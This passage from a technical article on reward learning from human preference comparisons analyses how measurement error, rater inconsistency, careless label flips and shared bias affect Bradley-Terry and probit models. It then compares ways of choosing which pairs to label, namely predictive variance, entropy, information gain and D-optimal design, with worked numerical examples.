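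An error in the inputs leads to the same curve. Take a linear reward with weights $\eta$, and suppose the rater responds to $\Delta\phi + u$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the recorded feature difference and $u$ is Gaussian error with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) gives the example of a real dose that deviates from the planned one. The gap the rater perceives has mean $\Delta$, the true gap, and variance $s^2 = \eta^\top \Sigma\, \eta$, the same expression as for actuator error in the fuselage model. If the rater picks the output that seems better, the chance of picking A is $\Phi(\Delta/s)$. If the rater's judgement also fluctuates with a variance of 1 for other reasons, the chance is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{1+s^2})$.

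An error with the same variance for every pair therefore divides all the weights by the same number. Suppose the true weights are 2 and 1, and the rater misperceives each feature difference with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $s^2$ is 1.25 and the divisor is 1.5, so a probit model fitted to very many labels would have weights of 1.33 and 0.67. The ranking of outputs stays the same, but tuning changes, because dividing all rewards by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for drifting from the reference model by 1.5.

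This property of the probit curve appears in several fields. *Repeated Probit Regression When Covariates Are Measured With Error* (Follmann, Hunsberger and Albert, 1999) uses it for repeated yes-or-no outcomes. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) derives the same divisor for clinical trials whose analysis omits normally distributed patient characteristics.

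For the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, the rescaling is only approximate. If the perceived gap has an error variance of 1, a true gap of 1 produces the same answers as an error-free gap of 0.83, which is 17% smaller, and a true gap of 4 produces the same answers as an error-free gap of 3.54, which is 11% smaller. Shklyar (2015), in *Identifiability of logistic regression with homoscedastic error*, proved that this uneven shrinkage is enough in principle to work out the error variance from the answers alone, given at least four different input values. This is impossible with a probit curve. In practice the difference is tiny. Rescaling every gap by 0.83 would predict that 96.5% of labels favour the better output at a true gap of 4, when the true figure is 97.2%, and a developer would need roughly 2,500 labels on that one pair to detect the discrepancy.

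Thurstone also warned that observed proportions of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable guides to the distance between two samples, and he weighted each by the inverse of its squared standard error. For a fixed number of judgements, the weight is $Z^2/[p(1-p)]$, where $Z$ is the height of the normal curve at the point that corresponds to $p$. This is again slope squared over variance. The weight is 0.63 for the 55% pair and 0.07 for the 99% pair, so the preference for near-ties does not depend on choosing the logistic curve.

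Even in this favourable case, nobody can measure a rater's fluctuations on their own, whereas an engineer can look up an actuator's tolerance or test the actuator separately. Thurstone pointed out in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that a single fluctuation is never recorded separately, because every judgement combines at least two of them. He used their standard deviation as the unit of his scale. A reward scale has the same problem. Doubling every reward and halving the rater's consistency leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so a developer can learn from the labels that one rater is twice as consistent as another, but not how consistent either is in absolute terms.

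The other difference is that repeated readings at one setting in the fuselage model all contain the same actuator error, whereas a rater's perception varies each time (unless the rater remembers the earlier answer), so repeated labels average out the variation. A gap in the developer's records is more like an actuator error. Suppose raters check whether a reply's sources exist, but the features don't record this. Every rater then responds to the same unrecorded difference, so fifty labels on one pair will accurately measure how much raters prefer one reply to the other but do little to improve the developer's estimate of the weights. Only labels on other pairs can average out this error.

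### Other kinds of inconsistency

Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, but only the noise resembles an actuator's error. The table lists the main sources of inconsistency and the effect of additional labels on each.

| Source | Effect on the answers | Do more labels average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating perception | Near-ties go either way | Yes |
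| Raters of different consistency | Pooled answers understate large gaps | The majority on each pair comes out right; gap sizes require a β for each rater |
| Differences that are hard to notice | A large gap looks like a near-tie | Very slowly, and never if no rater notices |
| Stable disagreement | Individuals are consistent but the group is split | No |
| Shared bias | Everyone leans the same way for the wrong reason | No |
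| Fatigue | Answers become more random during a session | Partly, if the order of the pairs is random |
| Careless reversals | Some answers come out backwards | The majority comes out right if ε is below 0.5; gap sizes require an estimate of ε |

#### Differences between raters and between pairs

A rater with consistency β prefers A with probability $p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) calls β a temperature, although a higher β means less randomness and a higher temperature in physics means more. The slope of $p$ with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $\beta p(1-p)$, so each label provides $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ of information about the gap. When the two options are tied ($\Delta = 0$), a rater with a β of 2 provides four times as much information per label as a rater with a β of 1.

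If half the labels come from raters with a β of 2 and half from raters with a β of 0.5, no single β fits the pooled labels. They look like the labels of a rater with a β of 1.25 when the gap is very small, but 0.69 when the gap is 4, because the less consistent raters still sometimes choose the worse output. A reward model that ignores the difference between raters will underestimate large gaps, however many labels the developer buys.

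Consistency can also vary from one question to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each label with log odds of $b + \beta\Delta$, where β now measures how much attention raters give the question and $b$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first reply. (The log odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and in the plain Bradley-Terry model they equal the reward gap.) A pair can be hard because the outputs are close or because the difference is hidden. Suppose $b$ is 0 and one pair has a gap of 0.3 and a β of 1. Another pair has a gap of 3 because one reply contains a well-disguised false claim, but raters skim it, so β is 0.1. In both pairs, 57% of raters prefer the better output, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which pair is which.

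Each label's information about the gap is 0.24 for the close pair and 0.0024 for the hidden one. Finding the better output with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 37 labels for either pair, according to a lower bound of Xing's, and about 120 with a simple majority vote. But a wrong answer on the hidden pair loses ten times as much reward. A rule that selects pairs with answers near 50% would treat the two alike and collect more labels on both. Xing argues that choosing which pairs to label cannot make up for a lack of attention from raters on the hidden one. Giving raters more time or a tool for checking facts would help more than asking a hundred of them to skim.

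Uneven attention can even make a fitted model rank outputs in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters attend closely only to the pair B and C. At the larger of the scales Xing considers, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority is right on every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited labels, spread equally over the three pairs, scores A at 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. B scores higher than A because its wide margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The same would happen if a careful rater judged B against C and careless raters judged the other pairs. This is a good reason to spread each rater's work over all kinds of pairs.

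In a Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but in the example they add up to 2. Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the replies of two chatbots. In 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. In simulations with sampling noise alone, they accounted for 2.5% on average, and reached 4.2% in under 1% of runs. The departure from Bradley-Terry is therefore probably real, but it is small. After a correction for sampling noise, the best single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Xing acknowledges that the loops need not come from inattention, since pooling votes across different prompts and different people can create them too.

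#### Disagreement, shared bias and fatigue

Thurstone developed his model for one person and extended it to groups only if they are not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples. Suppose a short reply is 2 points better than a long one for half of the raters and 2 points worse for the other half. Each rater picks the reply they prefer 88% of the time, but the pooled labels are split 50–50. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the split, but a reward model trained on them still gives both replies the same score, which is wrong for every rater.

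Asking the same people twice would distinguish firm but opposite preferences from a true tie. If they don't remember their first answers, raters with firm preferences repeat their choice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for raters facing a true tie. Two different raters drawn at random agree half the time in both cases, so collecting each label from a new rater can't distinguish them.

Shared bias is worse, because neither repeating comparisons nor adding new raters will expose it. In Xing's model, a liking for a familiar format adds a bonus to the score of every output in that format. If raters would score A 1 point higher on reflection, but B's format adds 1.5 points when they are in a hurry, the log odds of preferring A are −0.5 and only 38% of raters choose it. Collecting a thousand more labels would strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer. The loops don't reveal the bias either,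 because a bonus attached to each output fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. To detect it, a developer needs evidence beyond the ordinary labels, such as answers whose correctness an expert has checked.

Fatigue lowers β over time. A rater whose β falls from 1 to 0.5 during a session picks the better output of a pair with a gap of 2 in 88% of cases at the start and 73% at the end. If the pairs arrive in random order, fatigue adds randomness across all types of pairs and somewhat shrinks the large gaps that the reward model estimates, much like a mixture of raters. If all the medical questions come last, the reward model will underestimate the gaps in medicine. A selection rule can also create this problem. As the reward model improves, the rule may pick closer and closer pairs, and a developer who sees answers becoming more random cannot tell whether the pairs are closer or the rater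 is tired.

### Careless reversals

A rater may also have a clear preference and press the wrong button, or stop reading halfway. Let ε be the flip rate, the chance that an answer is reversed for reasons unrelated to the reward gap. A label favours A if the rater prefers A and no reversal occurs, or if the rater prefers B and one does. The chance of this is

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,[1-\sigma(\Delta)] = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

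Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this formula to correct the training of language models for reversed labels. The slope of $P$ is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma'(\Delta)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, and the variance of a label is $P(1-P)$. Slope squared over variance gives

$$I(\Delta) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\sigma'(\Delta)^2}{P(1-P)}.$$

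With ε at 0, this reduces to $\sigma'(\Delta)$, which is the $p(1-p)$ of the plain Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward gap | Information, ε = 0 | Information, ε = 0.1 | Share that remains | Labels for a standard error of 0.5, ε = 0 | Same, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 64% | 16 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 43% | 39 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11% | 227 | 2,030 |

Careless reversals do the most damage on clear-cut pairs. At a gap of 4, an attentive rater picks the worse output 1.8% of the time. The frequency of these rare choices distinguishes a gap of 4 from one of 3 or 5. With a flip rate of 0.1, the worse output is labelled as better 11.4% of the time, and about six in seven of those labels are reversals. Even a flip rate of 0.02 removes 55% of the information at a gap of 4, compared with 8% at a tie.

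By contrast, if β falls from 1 to 0.5, a label on a tie loses three quarters of its information, but at a gap of 4 the information rises from 0.018 to 0.026. It rises because the less consistent rater dissents often enough for the rate to be measurable. A developer should therefore give different pairs to two raters who both seem unreliable if one wavers and the other slips.

Reversals also distort the gaps unevenly. If a developer fits a plain Bradley-Terry model to a very large number of labels on individual pairs with a flip rate of 0.1, a gap of 2 is estimated as 1.42 and a gap of 4 as 2.05. The estimate cannot exceed 2.20, however large the true gap, because at least a tenth of the labels favour the worse output. A constant input error instead shrinks all gaps by about the same factor.

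Some analyses count every noisy label as the same fraction of a clean one. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines reliable labels with labels that a language model generates for itself. Its theorem on when the mixture helps counts each noisy label as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one, so 1,000 labels with a flip rate of 0.1 count as 640 clean ones. In terms of Fisher information, this is the best case and holds only for ties. On pairs with a gap of 4, the same 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 110 clean ones. The formula also shows that the information falls to zero at a flip rate of 0.5 and rises again above it, so a rater who reverses every answer is as informative as one who reverses none, provided the developer knows about the reversal.

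#### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues object to assuming a constant flip rate, because the chance of an error should depend on what the rater is reading. They estimate a separate flip rate ε for each pair from the length of the two replies, the probability the language model assigns to their wording, and the reward gap the model currently implies. Long replies strain a rater's attention, and improbable text tends to be hard to follow.

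Errors that are more common on harder examples need not do much harm. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) studies experts who sort examples into classes. If an expert assigns each class with exactly the probability that the evidence supports, the resulting labels are as informative as the true classes, even though many are wrong. Several sets of such labels can be more informative than one set of true classes, because they show how uncertain each example's class is. The randomness in the Bradley-Terry model is benign in the same way, because raters err more often as the gap between two options shrinks, and their error rate therefore reveals the size of the gap.

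Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulate much harsher errors in comparisons between clips of moving robots. In one version, the chance of a reversal is one over the squared distance between the two clips, capped at 1. In another, the simulated rater reverses every answer on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps. Both can push the flip rate for similar or close pairs above 0.5, so most answers are wrong and collecting more labels makes a wrong majority more likely. Near-ties, the best pairs to collect under the Bradley-Terry model, then become the worst. A real person who can't tell two clips apart would presumably guess, which gives a flip rate of at most 0.5, so these simulations are better treated as stress tests than as descriptions of raters. A misleading surface feature, such as the familiar format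 in the earlier example, could still produce reliably wrong answers on some pairs.

Clear-cut pairs are still useful for estimating the flip rate, ε. At a gap of 4, most answers in favour of the worse output are careless slips once ε reaches a few percent, so the frequency of these answers is a fairly direct measure of ε. Ties are useless for this because raters choose each output half the time whatever the flip rate.

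## Choosing pairs by predictive variance and information gain

VWAL, the variance rule from the fuselage work, can be adapted to preference comparisons by labeling the pair whose reward gap has the largest predictive variance. Because raters give only choices, rather than numeric measurements like a laser's, the rule needs a model that can estimate variances from choices.

### A Gaussian process fitted to choices

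Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start by giving the scores of all outputs a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. Two outputs with features $x$ and $x'$ have covariance $\exp(-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x - x'\rVert^2)$, so similar outputs tend to have similar scores, and $\kappa$ controls how quickly the similarity fades. When a rater compares A and B, Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each score, and the rater picks whichever output comes out higher. The chance of picking A is

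$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

which is Thurstone's curve with equal and uncorrelated fluctuations.

The posterior from this likelihood and the prior has no closed form, so Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable set of scores, which is a convex problem, and replace the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature there. For a new pair, this Gaussian gives mean scores $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and a variance $v$ of the gap (as before, the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance). The predicted chance that the rater prefers A is $\Phi\big((\mu_A - \mu_B)/\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + v}\big)$. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct outputs, but repeat labels on the same outputs add almost no time.

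The noise term tolerates noise "in the inputs or the preference relations", so a single variance, $\sigma^2$, covers both input error and rater inconsistency. That is reasonable if the noise is about the same for every pair, but the model does not represent careless reversals or differences between raters. Chu and Ghahramani estimate $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ by maximising the probability of the observed answers. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to people who cannot tell close options apart and to people with several conflicting goals.

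Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, simplify the model by working with the gap directly. The gap is itself a Gaussian process whose inputs are pairs, and the covariance between the gaps of (A, B) and (C, D) is

$$k(A,C) + k(B,D) - k(A,D) - k(B,C),$$

where $k$ is the covariance between two outputs' scores. Suppose the scores are unrelated and each has variance 1. The gap between A and B then has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap between A and C, because both contain A's score, so a label on one pair is also informative about the other. Houlsby and colleagues choose the unit of reward so that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$, and the Gaussian process examples below do the same.

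The variance left after a comparison depends on the rater's answer, whereas in the fuselage model it does not depend on what the laser reads. If a gap has mean 2 and variance 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 92%. The variance falls to 0.87 if the rater does prefer A, and to 0.58 if the rater prefers B. A rule that looks ahead therefore has to average over both answers.

### Three scores that disagree

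Variance of the gap is one measure of uncertainty about a pair. Another is the entropy of the predicted answer,

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. A third, information gain, is the amount by which a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model. The three can each favour a different pair:

| Pair | Mean gap | Variance of the gap | Chance that the rater prefers A | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
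|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | 5 | **4** | 99% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Known tie | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | **1.00** | 0.04 |
| Open question | 1 | 2 | 72% | 0.86 | **0.35** |

The clear favourite has the most uncertain gap, but the rater will almost certainly choose A whether the gap is 4 or 6, so the label reveals little. This problem doesn't arise when VWAL is used on the fuselage, because measurements there are equally precise at every force setting. The known tie has the least predictable answer, but the model already estimates its gap well, and most of the unpredictability comes from the rater.

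Information gain is the difference between two entropies:

$$I = \underbrace{h\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)}_{\text{entropy of the predicted answer}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\big]}_{\text{average entropy under each reward model}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that one reward model assigns to A being preferred, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the posterior. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule that maximises this quantity Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), because the score is high when models confidently make conflicting predictions.

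Information gain is the epistemic part of the entropy split described earlier, and a rule based on entropy alone does not separate that part out. Two pairs can both have a predicted 50% chance that the rater picks response A, and so an entropy of 1 bit each. One is a tied pair, for which every plausible reward model gives A a 50% chance. The models' average entropy is then also 1 bit, so the information gain is 0 and neither answer would change the posterior. The other is a disputed pair, for which half of the models give A a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%. Their average entropy is 0.29 bits, so the information gain is 0.71 bits. If the rater picks A, the models that favoured A go from half of the posterior to 95% of it.

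This is consistent with the earlier result that near-ties have the most Fisher information, because information gain also depends on how much is left to learn. When the remaining uncertainty is small, the gain in bits is approximately 0.72 times the Fisher information times the variance of the gap. A tie is therefore a good choice while its gap is still uncertain, but comparing it provides no information once the gap is known.

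Entropy fails more obviously on near-copies. If two outputs are identical, the predicted chance of either being preferred is always 50%, so the pair's entropy is as high as it can be. Volume removal, a rule popular in robotics that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, has the same fault. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical options maximises the volume removal score and minimises information gain. Participants in their user studies also found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

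### Computing information gain

Taken literally, the definition of information gain asks for a refit of the reward model after each possible answer to each candidate pair. For the 24,000 pairs in Han and colleagues' simulated test, that would be 48,000 refits per label. The formula with two entropies gives the same quantity from the current posterior alone. With samples from that posterior, the calculation goes as follows:

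1. Draw $M$ reward models from the posterior and score every output with each of them.
2. For a candidate pair, convert each model's reward gap into a chance $p_m$ that the rater prefers A.
3. Average the $p_m$ and compute the entropy of the average.
4. Compute the entropy of each $p_m$ separately and average the results.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3.
6. Label the pair with the largest difference, update the posterior, and start again.

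The expensive part is scoring the outputs, and there are far fewer outputs than pairs. Han and colleagues' 24,000 pairs come from 3,200 outputs.

Choosing greedily, one pair at a time, can miss a better sequence, but finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and Palan's team show that, if sampling errors are ignored, a greedy sequence three times as long as the best sequence captures at least 95% as much information. The score assumes that the model is updated after each label, so a developer who sends out the hundred top-scoring pairs at once may get a hundred nearly identical comparisons.

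For a Gaussian process, Houlsby and colleagues derive a formula that needs no samples. If the gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $C^2 = \tfrac{\pi \ln 2}{2} \approx 1.09$, the information gain is approximately

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{v+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(v+C^2)}\right).$$

This formula produced the last column of the table above. On a cancer classification dataset, using it instead of extensive sampling lost only 0.16% of the information available from the best candidate. The losses from approximating the posterior were larger: 42% for the Laplace approximation and 7.5% for expectation propagation, a slower iterative method. If the extra computation is feasible, a developer should probably use expectation propagation for selection, even if both methods give similar predictions.

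Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, adapt the formula to robot trajectories and use the Laplace approximation for speed. The second term of their printed formula mistakenly uses half the noise variance of the first. As a result, a pair whose gap is known to be exactly 1 in Houlsby and colleagues' units scores 0.23 bits instead of 0, so the 2011 formula is a better starting point for an implementation. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) also takes its Gaussian process version from the 2011 formula, and applies it to people's moral preferences.

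Researchers working with neural networks often use a simpler score called disagreement, which is the variance of the predicted chances across models. It can rank pairs differently from information gain. Suppose half of the models give A a 60% chance of being preferred and half give it 40%. For another pair, the chances are 99% and 81%. Disagreement is slightly higher for the first pair (0.010 against 0.008), but information gain is higher for the second (0.078 bits against 0.029). In the second pair, half of the models give B a 1% chance and half give it 19%, so a single label preferring B would be strong evidence for the latter half.

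But all the models rank A higher in the 99/81 pair, so its label is no use to a developer who only needs the correct order. Zhao and Jun raised the same objection to D-optimality. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that the measure of uncertainty should match the task. They define a measure that counts only disagreement over which answer is most likely. The 99/81 pair scores 0 on this measure, and the 60/40 pair scores 0.1. In their active learning experiments, it consistently did better than information gain. This is a reason to doubt that information gain is the best rule for every purpose, although the experiments were not about preference comparisons.

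### What careless reversals do to the score

To allow for a flip rate $\varepsilon$, a developer replaces each $p_m$ in step 2 with $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p_m$ and leaves the other steps unchanged. This moves every prediction towards 50%, so the predictions differ less between models and each one is less certain.

| Predictions of the two halves of the models | Information gain, ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
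|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 99% and 81% | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

A flip rate of 0.1 cuts the 95/5 pair's score by 42% and the 99/81 pair's by 67%. The 99/81 pair loses more for the same reason that clear-cut pairs do, and at a flip rate of 0.25 its score falls below the 60/40 pair's. No single discount applied afterwards would give the same ranking, so the formula has to include flip noise before the pairs are ranked.

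Rater errors raise the entropy of an answer without making it more informative. For a pair with a known gap of 4 in the Bradley-Terry model, a flip rate of 0.1 raises the entropy from 0.13 to 0.51 bits, but the label still adds no information because the gap is already known. If raters make more errors on some pairs than on others, choosing pairs by entropy will favor the error-prone ones.

### Posteriors for large reward models

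Gaussian processes work best with few features, about ten at most according to the slides for Stanford's course on preference learning, whereas the last layer of a language model has thousands. Training a neural reward model normally produces a single set of weights and no posterior, so developers approximate the posterior in several ways.

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately from different random starting points, and the developer treats them as samples from the posterior. The method is simple, but five models take five times the training and memory of one. Five samples also give a noisy estimate of the variance. If the posterior is Gaussian, the estimate's standard error is about 71% of the true variance, compared with 14% for a hundred samples. A rule that picks the highest of thousands of such estimates will often pick pairs that scored high by chance. Dropout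 takes less training and memory because it creates variants of a single model by switching off random parts of the network, but Zhou and Biyik cite several studies that found it approximates the posterior poorly.

Epistemic neural networks produce many scores from one large shared network by adding heads, which are small networks that turn its features into scores. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attaches a hundred "prior" heads and a hundred "differential" heads to a reward model with about nine billion parameters. In this kind of design, the prior heads keep their random initial weights, and training adjusts the differential heads so that the sum of each prior head and its differential head fits the labels. Where there are no labels, the scores differ because the prior heads are random. The heads add very few parameters, whereas five full copies of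 the model would have about 45 billion in total. In simulations, the whole method needed less than a tenth of the usual number of labels, though other changes to the training contributed to that reduction.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of heads on a frozen network, so the heads can disagree only about how to weigh the features the network already computes. If those features do not capture whether a reply's sources exist, every head will miss a false citation, and the estimated uncertainty will be small.

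How a rule combines the heads also affects which pair it selects. Infomax, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues test, computes a separate confidence interval for each output's reward and selects the pair with the widest range of possible answers, ignoring the covariance between the two rewards. The near-copies from the first section have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. If two unrelated outputs have standard deviations of 0.7 and all four outputs have the same mean reward, Infomax selects the near-copies, because 1 + 1 is more than 0.7 + 0.7. But the standard deviation of the actual reward gap is 0.32 for the near-copies and 0.99 for the unrelated outputs. A developer can avoid this error with almost no extra computation by subtracting the two rewards within each head and then measuring how much the gaps vary across heads.

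Last-layer methods also keep the network fixed, but compute a Gaussian posterior for the weights of the final layer. In the version on the Stanford slides, its covariance is

$$\Sigma = \Big(\sigma_0^{-2} I + \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,\Delta\phi_t\,\Delta\phi_t^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of each weight and the sum runs over the labels collected so far. The variance of a new pair's gap is $\Delta\phi^\top \Sigma\, \Delta\phi$. With 4,096 features, $\Sigma$ has about 17 million entries, which is small next to the language model itself. The frozen features impose the same limit as before. Sampling the last-layer weights with a Markov chain avoids the Gaussian approximation, but the chain has to run again after every label.

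Zhou and Biyik let the whole network vary, but only in a limited number of directions. They first train the reward model briefly on a small dataset and extract 200 main directions from the path its weights take. They then keep a Gaussian posterior over the weights' position along those directions. After each label, they update the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, without revisiting old labels. Their method ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models and over 40 times as fast as Markov chain sampling.

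Those tests mostly used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models built on large language models. Storage alone would be a problem, since 200 directions for a model with 7 billion parameters amount to 1.4 trillion numbers. Zhou and Biyik also designed the method for one rater at a time. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot represent two groups of raters with opposite tastes.

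### When the assumed noise is wrong

If the assumed noise is close to zero, each reward model predicts the answer with near certainty, so the second term of the formula drops out and information gain reduces to entropy. If the assumed noise is very high, all predictions are close to 50%, and information gain becomes proportional to the variance of the gap. Among the three pairs in the first table, with the posterior unchanged, the known tie ranks first when the assumed standard deviation of the noise is divided by 20, and the clear favourite does when it is multiplied by 10.

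Houlsby and colleagues tested entropy-based selection on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes. It performed poorly because it does not account for noise in the observations. On many of their real datasets it did as well as BALD, and they took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Their preference data came from converted regression datasets, not from raters, so the noisy artificial dataset may be the better guide to human labels.

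Assuming the wrong flip rate also distorts what the model learns from each label. Suppose a pair's gap in the Bradley-Terry model is equally likely to be 4 or −4, the true flip rate is 0.1, and the rater mistakenly picks the worse output. A model that assumes the true rate then puts the odds at about 8 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion, and the pair's information gain falls from 0.49 to 0.21 bits. A model that assumes a flip rate of 0 puts the odds at 55 to 1, and the information gain falls from 0.87 to 0.09 bits. The pair then ranks much lower, so the rule is unlikely to select it again and the mistake may go uncorrected.

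Assuming too much noise wastes labels. For the same pair, reaching 99% confidence takes a lead of three labels for one output if the assumed flip rate is 0.1, and six if it is 0.3. The rule therefore keeps selecting pairs that raters have already settled. This error is easier to notice than assuming too little noise, because the repeated labels will agree more often than the model predicts.

Zhou and Biyik's filter treats a label as a measurement of the predicted chance, with Gaussian noise of a preset variance. The actual variance of a label is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3. A preset of 0.25 would therefore give a label on the gap of 3 only 18% of its proper weight, while a preset of 0.045 would give a label on a tie more than five times its proper weight.

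A developer who is unsure of the noise level can include it in the posterior, but the score then needs a correction unless the developer also wants to learn the noise level. Suppose all the models give a pair a gap of 4, but half have a flip rate of 0 and half have a flip rate of 0.2. The ordinary formula gives this pair 0.08 bits, all of it information about the flip rate. Houlsby and colleagues give a variant for such nuisance parameters. It averages the predictions over the noise levels compatible with each reward function before computing the second entropy, which reduces this pair's score to 0.

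## Choosing pairs by D-optimal design

D-optimal design needs only one fitted reward model and a matrix that summarises how much information the labels so far provide about its weights, while computing information gain takes many samples from a posterior over reward models. Developers apply D-optimality here to the weights that produce the scores, whereas DOWAL applied it to the covariance parameters of a Gaussian process.

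### The information matrix and the greedy score

Let $z$ be the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors (written $\Delta\phi$ earlier). After some labels, the information matrix of a linear reward model is

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_t w_t\, z_t z_t^\top, \qquad w_t = p_t(1-p_t).$$

The term $\lambda I$ represents prior knowledge and keeps $M$ invertible until the labels cover every direction. The weight $w$ is how much information a label gives about its pair's gap. It is unrelated to the weights $W_j$ in VWAL.

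The predictive variance of a new pair's gap is $v = z^\top M^{-1} z$. A label on that pair adds $w\,zz^\top$ to the matrix, and a standard identity gives the new determinant:

$$\det(M + w\,zz^\top) = \det(M)\,\big(1 + w\, z^\top M^{-1} z\big).$$

The log determinant therefore rises by $\log(1 + w\,v)$. A greedy D-optimal rule picks the pair with the largest $w\,v$, whereas VWAL ranks pairs by $v$ alone and an entropy rule ranks them in the same order as $w$ alone.

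Choosing pairs by D-optimality is also close to choosing them by information gain. Half of the D-optimality score, with the logarithm in base 2, is the drop in entropy of a Gaussian posterior with covariance $M^{-1}$. For small values this is $0.72\,w\,v$ bits, the approximation to information gain given earlier. The two rules differ most at the start of collection, when the gaps are still uncertain, because D-optimality computes $w$ from a single estimate of the gap. If the estimate is 5 with a standard deviation of 3, $w$ is 0.007 at the estimate, but its average over the plausible gaps is about 0.04. Averaging $w$ over the posterior avoids undervaluing such pairs.

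### An example with three pairs

Suppose a reward model has two features, length and accuracy, with weights currently estimated at 0 and 2. Earlier labels have produced the matrix $M = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, so the length weight is known much more precisely than the accuracy weight. The responses in candidate pair a differ by two units of length, those in pair b by one unit of accuracy, and those in pair c by two units of accuracy.

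| Pair | $z$ | Gap | Variance $v$ | $w$, ε = 0 | $w\,v$, ε = 0 | $w$, ε = 0.1 | $w\,v$, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.160 | **0.064** |
| b | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.0 | 0.105 | **0.105** | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| c | (0, 2) | 4 | **4.0** | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

Choosing by variance alone would select pair c, but one response in c is the clear favourite, so a label would reveal little. The D-optimal choice is pair b, by a narrow margin. A label on pair b would raise the determinant of $M$ from 10 to 11.05, compared with 11.00 for pair a and 10.71 for pair c.

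With a flip rate of 0.1, $w$ follows the earlier formula for careless reversals. If $M$ is held fixed, D-optimality now picks a, because a is a tie and ties lose the least information to reversals. Each label on a makes the length weight better known and lowers a's score, so after seven labels the better choice is b, which informs the accuracy weight.

### The best gap for a single feature

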